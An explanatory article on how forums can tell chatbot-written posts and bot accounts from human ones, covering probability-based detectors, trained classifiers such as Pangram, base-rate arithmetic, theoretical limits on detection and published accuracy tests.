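# Detecting chatbot-written forum posts, and whether AI providers' records could identify bot accounts

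## What is a forum trying to detect?

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a piece of text. Online forums became interested in it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone produce a fluent answer in seconds. Moderators, who are volunteers on sites such as Reddit, now have to judge whether a person wrote a fluent post and whether a person runs the account behind it. Chatbot companies could in principle help, because they can mark what their systems write or keep a copy of it.

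A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "my bread did not", for example, it might assign 60% to "rise", 5% to "brown", and tiny fractions to thousands of others. The software picks one token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, compares this step to a roll of virtual dice. This randomness is why the same question can get a different answer each time, but the underlying probabilities leave regularities in the wording that other software can look for. The procedure is the same whether the text ends up on a forum or elsewhere.

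People who complain about "bots" on a forum often confuse the question of who worded a post with the question of whether a person is behind the account. A machine-written post is one whose wording came mainly from an LLM, whoever submitted it. A bot account is one that posts automatically, with no person deciding on each post. A person can submit a machine-written post from an ordinary account. Bot accounts can also post text that people wrote, for instance by copying popular old comments.

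Forums also differ in whether they object to AI-written text or to automated accounts. Reddit as a company tolerates AI-written text but wants a live person behind the account, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) describes the work of moderating AskHistorians, a Reddit community that promises answers from experts. There, it matters a good deal whether a person wrote the text, even when a person posted it.

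### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone on a baking forum asks why their sourdough keeps collapsing and gets four replies. A retired baker writes the first from experience, without help. A member in Lisbon writes the second in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it, or writes it in rough English and has the chatbot polish it. A third member, who likes to look helpful, pastes the question into a chatbot and posts the answer without reading it. The fourth reply comes from a script that someone started weeks ago, which sends the question to an LLM and posts whatever comes back.

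The baker's reply is human on both counts, and the script's reply is human on neither. The pasted reply has a person behind it, though that person contributed only a few clicks. The translated reply is harder to classify because an LLM produced its English wording, which makes it count as machine-written, but every idea came from the woman in Lisbon, who may know more about sourdough than anyone else in the thread. If she asked the chatbot to polish her writing instead, whether the wording is still hers depends on how much it changed, which could range from a comma to the whole text.

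Replies like hers are probably common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to modify the user's own text. That figure covers writing of every kind, so the share among forum posts could be quite different.

In *LLM as posts on this forum*, a thread on the Mac Power Users forum, someone who moderates another large forum also distinguishes between spammers and good-faith members. The spammers post generated text in bulk and come back later to edit links into it, while the members run their own contributions through an LLM. Spammers are easy to handle by deleting their posts and banning them, but members need judging case by case. The moderator recognises spammers by their lack of any reputation on the forum and their later edits, neither of which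 is in the wording of the original post.

### What a text test can separate

A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it. A yes-or-no detector gives the translated reply, the pasted reply and the script's reply the same label, if it flags them at all. A more finely graded detector can separate some of the polished or translated posts from the others, but neither kind can tell the pasted reply from the script's.

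Even a better detector couldn't use wording alone to tell a chatbot reply pasted by a person from one posted by a script. The same kind of model produces both replies by the same procedure, so they could be identical, and identical text gets an identical score. Over hundreds of posts, a bot account may well repeat itself or keep recommending one brand of flour. A moderator can use that pattern, but it is evidence from the account's activity rather than from the wording of a single post.

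Polished text is less clear-cut, because the wording does differ and the detectors have improved. Detectors did badly in early 2025, when *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested twelve of them on 300 human-written texts that five LLMs had polished to varying degrees. Even when OpenAI's GPT-4o had made only minimal changes, individual detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts. For some detectors, the amount of polishing made little difference. One flagged 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing. Both the LLMs and the detectors in that test are now old.

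Newer detectors try to measure how much an LLM has edited a text. EditLens, developed largely by staff of the detection company Pangram, scores the extent of the changes from 0 to 1. *MixDetect* (2026) grades the editing word by word. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical and scientific writing, has a version with a third answer, "AI-polished", because its yes-or-no version could not separate polished text from generated text.

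The most careful check on polished text comes from scientific peer review, where some conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish their reports but not to generate them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs polish reviews from 2017 or earlier, with instructions to keep the content. They then ran the reviews through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, which label text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, compared with 0% and 1% of the originals. The two detectors rarely agreed on the remaining polished reviews. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them "Human", while GPTZero labelled 10.5% of them "Human" and most of the others "Mixed". Either label is defensible for a polished review, which makes it hard to base a rule on them.

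The same researchers imitated the Lisbon case by using Google Translate and DeepL to translate English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. Pangram labelled roughly 1% of the results as fully AI-generated for the best combination of language and translator, and more for others.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reports a much higher error rate. Three LLMs edited texts that people had written, including Reddit posts, and produced 273,420 edited versions. A small public version of EditLens placed 27.0% of these in its AI-generated range and 5.2% in its human range. Much of the gap between 27% and 3% is probably due to how heavily the LLMs rewrote the texts. In more than half of the edited versions, the changes amounted to between 60% and 80% of the text, counted in words. The detector placed 0.1% of texts in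 the AI-generated range when the changes came to less than 20%, and 47% when they came to more than 80%.

That is reasonable behaviour for a test of wording, but a member whose chatbot rewrites her post freely can get the same verdict as a member who contributed nothing, and she may not have asked for a free rewrite. Saha, Juneja and their co-workers noticed that LLMs sometimes added new content to a review when asked only to improve its grammar and clarity, especially if the prompt did not tell them to preserve the content.

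Some research tries to detect who supplied a text's ideas as well as who worded it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's creator, who decides its content and the order of its argument, from its editor, who decides the phrasing. It tries to identify the creator from how clauses relate to one another. In the paper's data, people more often attributed claims to a source or placed events in time, while LLMs more often elaborated on what they had just written, and these habits persisted after the other party polished the text. The paper's detector sorts texts into four classes: human, human with LLM polish, LLM, and LLM text reworked to pass as human. Averaged over the classes, it caught about 83% of the texts that belonged to a class and wrongly included 1% of those that did not. That is encouraging for the member in Lisbon, but the test material was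 news, essays, scientific abstracts and the like, and a three-line reply about sourdough has much less argument to analyse. The method also can't tell a script's post from a pasted one, since both have the same creator and the same editor.

### Error rates and the base rate

If a forum cares only about wording and has settled what to do about polish, how far it can trust a flag depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all posts that are machine-written, which varies by forum and which nobody knows exactly.

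At a base rate of 5%, which is plausible for Reddit going by an estimate that Gilbert cites, 500 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 450 of those posts and misses 50. It also flags 95 of the other 9,500 posts, so 83% of its 545 flags are correct.

On a forum where the base rate is 0.5%, only 50 of the 10,000 posts are machine-written, and the same detector flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, or about 100. More than two-thirds of the flagged posts were therefore written by people, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

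With $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Half of a detector's flags are correct when $b = f/(d+f)$, where $b$ is the share of posts that are machine-written, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. For the detector in the example, that share is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. On any forum with a smaller share of machine-written posts, most of its flags are wrong. Fixing this requires lowering the false positive rate, because at a base rate of 0.5%, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only 5 correct flags per 10,000 posts.

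| Base rate | False positive rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |

*Each row assumes 10,000 posts and a detection rate of 90%.*

This is why Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for many practical uses, including spam detection and education. The number of false accusations also grows with the number of texts checked. Saha and colleagues point out that a conference with 75,000 reviews would wrongly accuse 75 reviewers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a large forum can receive that many posts quickly.

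Wrong flags can increase when people use a chatbot to polish their own posts. In the 5% example, suppose a chatbot lightly polished 2,000 of the 9,500 human-written posts, and the detector flags 3% of those instead of 1%. The number of wrong flags then rises from 95 to 135.

Bot accounts complicate this further because their base rate differs from that of machine-written posts. Suppose that each of the 545 flagged posts comes from a different account, and that scripts sent 50 of them while people pasted in another 400 that were machine-written. A moderator who banned all 545 accounts as bots would be wrong 495 times. In 95 of those cases, the detector would have flagged a human-written post. In the other 400, it would have correctly flagged machine-written text, but the moderator would have wrongly assumed that a bot posted it.

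### Other places to look

A forum has four possible sources of evidence. The text can show signs of who worded it, and anyone who can read the post can test the text. The account's behaviour can show signs of automation. Reddit uses posting speed and activity patterns to decide which accounts must confirm that a person runs them, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. The provider, the company that runs the LLM and gives access to it, can leave a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that the provider can later find with a key. The provider may also have records, which are stored copies of what its model wrote.

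Outsiders can study the text without anyone's permission, but using marks or records requires the provider's cooperation. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text* predicts that detection by outsiders will eventually become infeasible as models improve. That has not happened yet, at least for longer, unedited texts. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews in the peer-review test. If detection by outsiders does become infeasible, only the provider would have good evidence of whether a chatbot produced the wording.

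In a proposed provenance lookup, a forum would send a suspicious post to an AI provider and ask whether the provider's model produced it. The provider would check the post for its own watermark or compare the post with stored outputs, then report whether it found a match.

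## How does software judge a post from its text alone?

Some detectors use their own LLM to compute how likely each word of a post was. Others learn the difference between human and machine text from examples, or count simple features such as repeated phrases. Every method produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the detector flags a text.

### Scoring a text by its probabilities

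An LLM can score a finished post by computing the probability of each token given the ones before it. Chatbots favour likely tokens, so a post made up almost entirely of them is more suspect.

Suppose a reply on the baking forum reads "Let the dough rest overnight." Assume each word is one token and the detector's LLM gives these probabilities to the four words after "Let". The probabilities in this example are invented.

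| | the | dough | rest | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Surprisal | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so unlikely words have a high surprisal. The average here is 0.98. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that average, which comes to 2.7. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

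Suppose the retired baker instead writes "Let the dough sulk overnight." If "sulk" has a probability of 0.001 and the other words' probabilities stay the same, the average surprisal rises to 2.53 and the perplexity to 12.6. A detector that flags low perplexity would flag the first sentence but not this one.

Perplexity fails as a test when the prompt was unusual, because the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result had a higher perplexity than typical human writing, although anyone who knew the prompt would have expected the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist". Forum moderators have a slight advantage because they can see the question a reply answers, but they can't see what else the member told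 the chatbot.

*DetectGPT* gets around part of this problem by comparing a text with altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, reasoned that a chatbot has already chosen likely words, so most small changes will make its text less likely. Changes to a person's text could push the probability either way. The method blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times, scores every version with the LLM under suspicion and computes

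$$d = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x})$$

where $x$ is the original text and each $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version. A clearly positive $d$ suggests that the LLM wrote the text. In practice, Mitchell and colleagues also divide $d$ by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores, which helps a little.

In the invented example, "Let the dough rest overnight" has a log probability of −3.9. Suppose changing "rest" to "sit" lowers it to −4.8, changing "dough" to "mixture" lowers it to −5.6, and changing "overnight" to "until morning" lowers it to −6.1. The average of the three altered versions is −5.5, so $d$ is 1.6. The baker's sentence scores −10.1. Changing "sulk" to "rest" raises it to −3.9, while two other changes might lower it to −12.1 and −14.4. The average of these versions is also −10.1, so $d$ is zero.

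This takes about 100 rounds of scoring per text. It also works best with probabilities from the LLM that wrote the text, which a forum usually can't identify. The forum can use another LLM's probabilities instead, but the results are less accurate.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of the expense. Their method leaves the passage as it is and considers, at each position, which other tokens could have gone there. The LLM has to compute those probabilities anyway to score the original, so one pass is enough. The score is

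$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}$ is the average log probability the passage would have if each token were replaced with a random draw from the LLM's predictions, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of that log probability.

Suppose only four words could follow "Let the dough", namely "rest" (0.5), "rise" (0.3), "sit" (0.199) and "sulk" (0.001). A word drawn at random according to these probabilities has an average log probability of −1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. "Rest", at −0.69, is 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and "sulk", at −6.9, is about 14 standard deviations below it. The contrast would be less extreme with a real vocabulary.

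Bao and colleagues found that whole news passages typically scored about 3 if a machine wrote them and about 0 if a human did. Their method took about four minutes to run a set of tests that took *DetectGPT* 22 hours. It also worked fairly well when stand-in LLMs did the scoring. Some companies disclose only part of their models' predictions, and *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing part so that a closed model can do the scoring.

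*Binoculars*, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, corrects for context by division. It uses two closely related LLMs, and its score is

$$B = \frac{-\sum_i \log p_1(x_i)}{-\sum_i \sum_v p_1(v)\,\log p_2(v)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities at position $i$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The top is the text's total surprisal. The bottom is the surprisal to expect if one of the models had been choosing the words and the other had been scoring them. After a strange opening, both numbers go up and the ratio stays steady.

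If the expected surprisal in the baking example averages 1.3 per word, "Let the dough rest overnight" scores 0.98/1.3, or about 0.75, and the "sulk" version scores 1.95. *Binoculars* flags text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, so it would flag only the first version. It correctly flagged the capybara text, which scored 0.73.

A low score means only that an LLM could easily have produced the text. The US Constitution, for example, scored 0.76 because it appears so often in LLMs' training data. Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three scored low enough to be classified as machine-written. A forum post that quotes a well-known speech or a software licence at length could be misclassified for the same reason.

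All these scores reduce a text to an average. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that variation within the text matters too, because people mix routine phrases with unexpected ones. In a comparison of 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, surprisal generally varied more within the human essays. Their detector computes nine statistics, including how much surprisal changes from one token to the next, and passes them to a small classifier trained on labelled examples.

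### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples rather than relying on a theory about likely words. Developers show a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "machine", and training adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. The network may learn the wrong difference. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine examples mostly essays, it could score well by detecting whether a text is about restaurants.

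Pangram, whose detector several forums use, trains it on paired examples. For each human text, an LLM writes a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). For a review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the number of stars and the word count. For an essay, the LLM first suggests a title and then writes an essay to fit it. The developers remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" so that the network has to learn from the writing itself.

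The company had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. More than half were reviews, and about a million were questions and answers. Mirroring all of them would have cost too much, and most would have taught the network nothing, because it quickly learns to get the easy cases right. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of writing. Pangram therefore went looking for the hard cases:

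1. Train a first version on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human texts. Since people wrote everything in the pool, every flag is a mistake.
3. Take up to 10,000 of the mistakes from each kind of writing, have an LLM write a mirror of each, and add the texts and the mirrors to the training set.
4. Train again, and repeat until a new version is no better than the last.

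Without the mirrors in step 3, the network could learn that anything resembling a difficult human text is human. On texts that Pangram had held back from training, this process cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%, and from 2.52% to 0.009% for questions and answers. These are the company's own figures, for the same kinds of writing it trained on, and the rates may be higher on a forum with unusual writing habits.

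The 2024 detector gave a yes-or-no answer. Since version 3.0, Pangram has used EditLens, which scores how heavily an LLM edited a text, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026). In the 3.3 series, a score of up to 0.25 is labeled human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and anything higher AI. The detector scores segments of a long text separately before it assigns an overall label, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains for an earlier version.

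*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. A moderator who runs the Lisbon member's translated reply through Pangram is therefore using it on a kind of text its makers don't claim it can assess.

Pangram's commercial detector is closed, but the company has released two small EditLens models that run on a laptop, along with their training data and code, for non-commercial use.

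Another option is to skip the training and ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a human or an AI wrote a post. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested many recent LLMs in this role. The cost per 1,000 documents ranged from $1.39 for one of Meta's models to $89 for a large Qwen model. The chatbot judges the wording, as any other detector does, and doesn't search its provider's records. An instructor at Texas A&M University probably didn't realize this when pasting students' work into ChatGPT and asking whether it had written it, an incident recounted in *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Text*.

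### Counting words and compressing files

Some measures don't need a large model. A short program can measure sentence lengths, count punctuation marks, calculate the share of words that appear only once, or look for words that LLMs favour. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in LLM-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. However, their 14 measures of style gave consistent results only for text that an LLM had written from scratch, not for human text that an LLM had edited. Style is also easy to change, since a chatbot will drop its formal tone if the prompt asks for jokes.

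Compression measures repetition. The program gzip shrinks a file by replacing a repeated string of characters with a short pointer to where the string appeared before. The compression ratio is

$$R(x) = \frac{\text{compressed size of } x}{\text{original size of } x}$$

so a more repetitive text has a lower ratio. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, compared people and LLMs who had continued the same passages. The LLMs' continuations had lower ratios on average. The gap opened up after about 20 sentences, because the LLM text kept getting more repetitive while the human text levelled off.

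Few forum posts reach 20 sentences. Hadad and colleagues also compared old Reddit posts with posts from Moltbook, a site where LLM-driven agents talk to one another. In these shorter texts, the machine-written posts were slightly harder to compress than the human ones, so a rule based on the longer texts would have favored the wrong label. A classifier that combined compression with other simple measures still sorted 88% of the posts correctly. Some of that success may come from differences between the two sites, such as their topics, rather than from who wrote the posts.

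When there are millions of comments to check, simple methods appeal mainly because they need little computing power. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, started with 38 million Reddit comments. They decided against trained classifiers, which were too slow and had been trained mostly on news and essays. They also knew of no large labelled set of Reddit comments for retraining them. They chose *Fast-DetectGPT*, which needs only a small LLM. They used compression and readability only to describe the comments, not to decide who wrote them.

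The commercial detector Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). At that rate, checking the 9 million comments that La Cava and colleagues analysed, at roughly 290 words each, would have cost about $1.3 million.

The savings come with more errors, and how much those matter depends on the purpose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a free detector on its whole collection of web pages and Pangram 4 on a sample. Among 20,100 control pages, which should have contained no machine-written text, the free detector flagged 1,593 and Pangram flagged 2. A researcher who wants to know what share of the web is machine-written can estimate the free detector's false positive rate from pages like these and correct the total. A moderator can't use that correction to determine whether the detector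 flagged a particular member's post by mistake.

### Short posts and new models

Longer posts are easier to judge because evidence builds up faster than noise. In a score like that of *Fast-DetectGPT*, each token adds a little evidence and a lot of noise. If the tokens were independent, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number and the noise only in proportion to the square root of that number, so a post would have to be four times as long to stand out twice as clearly. The five-word baking example was so short that one unusual verb determined the result under every method.

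Short comments are hard to judge, so La Cava and colleagues ignored every comment under 250 tokens, which removed about three-quarters of their collection. Trained classifiers also have difficulty with short text, to varying degrees. For mathematical and scientific passages, *SnapJudge* reports that its own detectors caught more than 80% of machine-written passages under 100 words, while Pangram 4's detection rate depended much more on length.

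Forum posts can also be hard to judge because some advice can be worded in only a few ways. A baker and a chatbot may use nearly the same words to tell someone to feed a sourdough starter twice a day. Typing errors and slang raise the surprisal of human posts, which makes software less likely to mistake them for a chatbot's, but a chatbot can imitate both on request.

A trained classifier may also miss text from a new LLM, because it has learned the writing patterns of older ones. In 2024, Emi and Spero expected their detector to keep working as LLMs became more capable, and it did well on several models that were not in its training data. In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4, *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) had the model write counterparts to 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of the counterparts fully human. The detector did much better after an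 update in May, which presumably added GPT 5.4 text to its training data.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the updated version of Pangram on abstracts that various LLMs had rewritten. Pangram labelled between 26.5% and 45.2% of them fully human, depending on the field of science, and the result varied strongly with the version of the LLM. Rewriting keeps the original author's content, so these abstracts resemble a heavily polished post more than a pasted one. In both studies, Pangram's errors were mainly failures to detect LLM use. It correctly identified all 100 human abstracts in the first study and all but one of 5,000 in the second. A forum with an outdated detector would therefore mostly miss machine-written posts rather than accuse more people.

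Detectors that rely on probabilities need no retraining, but new LLMs could still make them less accurate. Hans and colleagues suspect that *Binoculars* can recognise text from unfamiliar LLMs because today's LLMs have similar designs and learned from similar data. If a new LLM differed in these respects, the detector's own LLMs would predict its word choices less accurately.

### Must detection fail in the end?

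Retraining a detector helps only while LLM text still differs from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that this difference will shrink as LLMs improve, and they set a limit on how well any detector could then perform. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) is a survey that covers this argument and the reply by Chakraborty and others. Four of the survey's authors also co-wrote the reply.

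The argument starts from the total variation distance, $TV$, between human and machine text, which is the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. $TV$ is 1 if the two kinds of text never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical. If $TV$ is 0.1, no detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch more than 11% of machine-written texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues state the limit in terms of AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one:

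$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

With $TV$ at 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, and tossing a coin would give 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but object that it covers a single text. Their example is a Twitter account that may or may not be a bot, where the investigator can read many posts. If all $n$ posts come from the same source and are independent of one another, the distance between the two possible *collections* of posts approaches 1:

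$$TV_n = 1 - e^{-nI + o(n)}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the two sources differ and is above zero unless they are identical, and $o(n)$ stands for a term that becomes negligible next to $n$. To reach an AUROC of $\varepsilon$ when the distance for one post is $\gamma$, the number of posts needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If LLMs improve until the statistical distance between a single LLM post and a single human post is halved, a detector needs about four times as many posts to be equally accurate. Longer posts also help because they give the detector more evidence.

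Both results can be true, so the disagreement is about how close machine text will get to human text and how much of it an investigator will have. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that bigger models are necessarily harder to detect. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which can make their writing less like human writing. Detectors easily catch unedited chatbot prose today, which fits that view but is weak evidence about models trained specifically to sound like forum members.

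The reply about quantity helps with some forum cases much more than others. If a new member has written only one three-line post, Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies in full. An account with 300 posts offers far more evidence, though less than 300 independent posts would, because an account tends to return to the same subjects. Pooling an account's posts assumes that they all have the same origin. If a member writes most of her own posts and pastes in a chatbot's answer once a month, the average over her account will look human.

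## How accurate are software and human readers on forum posts?

OpenAI released a free classifier for machine-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. According to Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, school administrators concluded that if OpenAI couldn't detect machine-written text, probably nobody could. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in calling that conclusion outdated, but most outside tests from 2025 and 2026 support the company on unedited texts of a few hundred words. Forum comments are often much shorter, and the evidence on them is thinner and less encouraging.

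### Three commercial detectors and 1,992 passages

The most detailed independent test is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in the results, gathered 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of about the same length. Jabarian and Imas then tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) on all the passages, along with an older free detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2, its 2019 model.

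None of this text came from a forum. The samples most like forum replies are probably the Amazon reviews, which average about 80 words, and the restaurant reviews, which average about 133.

At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Depending on the LLM, Pangram caught 97.3% to 98.7% of the machine-written passages and GPTZero caught 97.1% to 99.8%. Originality.ai caught 97% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 63% of those by Claude Opus 4. The free detector flagged 95% of the human passages, which makes it useless at that threshold.

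Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, since a detector that makes no mistakes on $n$ human texts could have a rate of up to about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Only 300 of the passages were reviews, so for short, informal text the rate could be as high as about 1%.

Jabarian and Imas also tuned the thresholds separately for each kind of text. Pangram's best threshold was 1 for novels and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, which suggests that no single setting is best for everything people post. With these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of Amazon reviews and 0.75% of restaurant reviews, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% and 1%. These figures are a best case, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test.

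The error rates that companies report for their own detectors are often lower, such as Pangram's 0.009% for questions and answers. One outside study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, came close to that with two wrong flags among 20,100 control pages (0.01%), though web pages are usually much longer than forum replies.

Two good detectors can disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which Pangram staff co-wrote, compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the 500 "human" articles but labelled 108 of the 500 "AI" articles human. The comparison can't show which detector was right, since nobody outside the newsrooms knows how the articles were written.

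### Choosing how many false accusations to accept

A forum can set its own threshold instead of using a detector company's default. Jabarian and Imas propose first setting a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate that the people in charge will tolerate. They then adjust each detector's threshold to keep its false positive rate at or below the cap, and compare how much machine-written text each one still catches. This comparison is fairer because a score of 0.7 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

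| Detector | Detection rate at a cap of 0.5% | At a cap of 1% | At a cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.6% or more | 99.7% or more | 99.9% or more |
| Originality.ai | 77.0–99.2% | 86.3–99.6% | 99.2–100% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 97.1–99.8% | 97.1–99.8% |

*Ranges cover the four LLMs in Jabarian and Imas's test. The thresholds met the caps only approximately.*

Nearly all of GPTZero's scores were close to 0 or 1, so its false positive rate stayed at 0.7% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. It detected 0% because it could get its false positive rate below 0.5% only by flagging nothing.

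A forum older than ChatGPT could apply the same method to its own archive, where a detector that flags a post from 2021 is almost certainly wrong. If it flags 30 of 10,000 posts from that year, its false positive rate on that forum is about 0.3%, at least for the way members wrote at the time. To measure the detection rate, the forum would also need posts it knows a chatbot wrote.

### Short posts and comments

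About 160 of the human passages in the NBER test had fewer than 50 words. Among these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews as machine-written, and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of each. Both flagged a smaller share of the blog fragments. Excluding a handful of news passages, Pangram missed at most 7% of the short texts from any one LLM, and GPTZero missed up to 20%. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short to score.

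On a forum where one post in 200 is machine-written, a false positive rate of 2% would make about four-fifths of the flags wrong. Pangram's real detection rate on short comments may also be lower than in this test, because some of the machine-written passages were too easy to identify. For example, one human blog fragment is a tasteless joke about "midgets", while Claude Sonnet 4's counterpart is a polite refusal to joke about people with dwarfism, which readers could recognise as machine-written without software.

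Tests on actual social media posts have mostly used free detectors. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) started from 300 Reddit posts that predate ChatGPT. Four LLMs wrote new posts to fit the real titles and comments in reply to the real posts, much as a chatbot would answer a pasted question. The paper measured accuracy by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. *Fast-DetectGPT* scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on posts. On comments, it scored 0.79 when GPT-4o had written them and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three LLMs.

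*Binoculars* did better on the comments, scoring 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. The study left out anything under 200 characters, so these figures don't cover the one-line replies that fill many threads.

One remedy is to train a detector on the kind of text it will judge. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), five ready-made detectors scored only 0.60 to 0.70 on single social media posts. Classifiers that the researchers trained on posts from the same collection scored 0.96 or better, but dropped to about 0.72 on a different collection. A forum that trained its own detector could therefore find that it worked well at first but much less well once someone started posting with a different LLM or prompt.

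The trained detector may also have learned something trivial. For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) built a set of 12,000 short texts about disasters. The machine-written ones came from a small open-weight model they had fine-tuned for the purpose. Fourteen ready-made combinations of method and model scored between 0.40 and 0.52, about what guessing would score. At a threshold that kept false positives low, the best of them caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts. Retraining raised another detector's score to 0.82.

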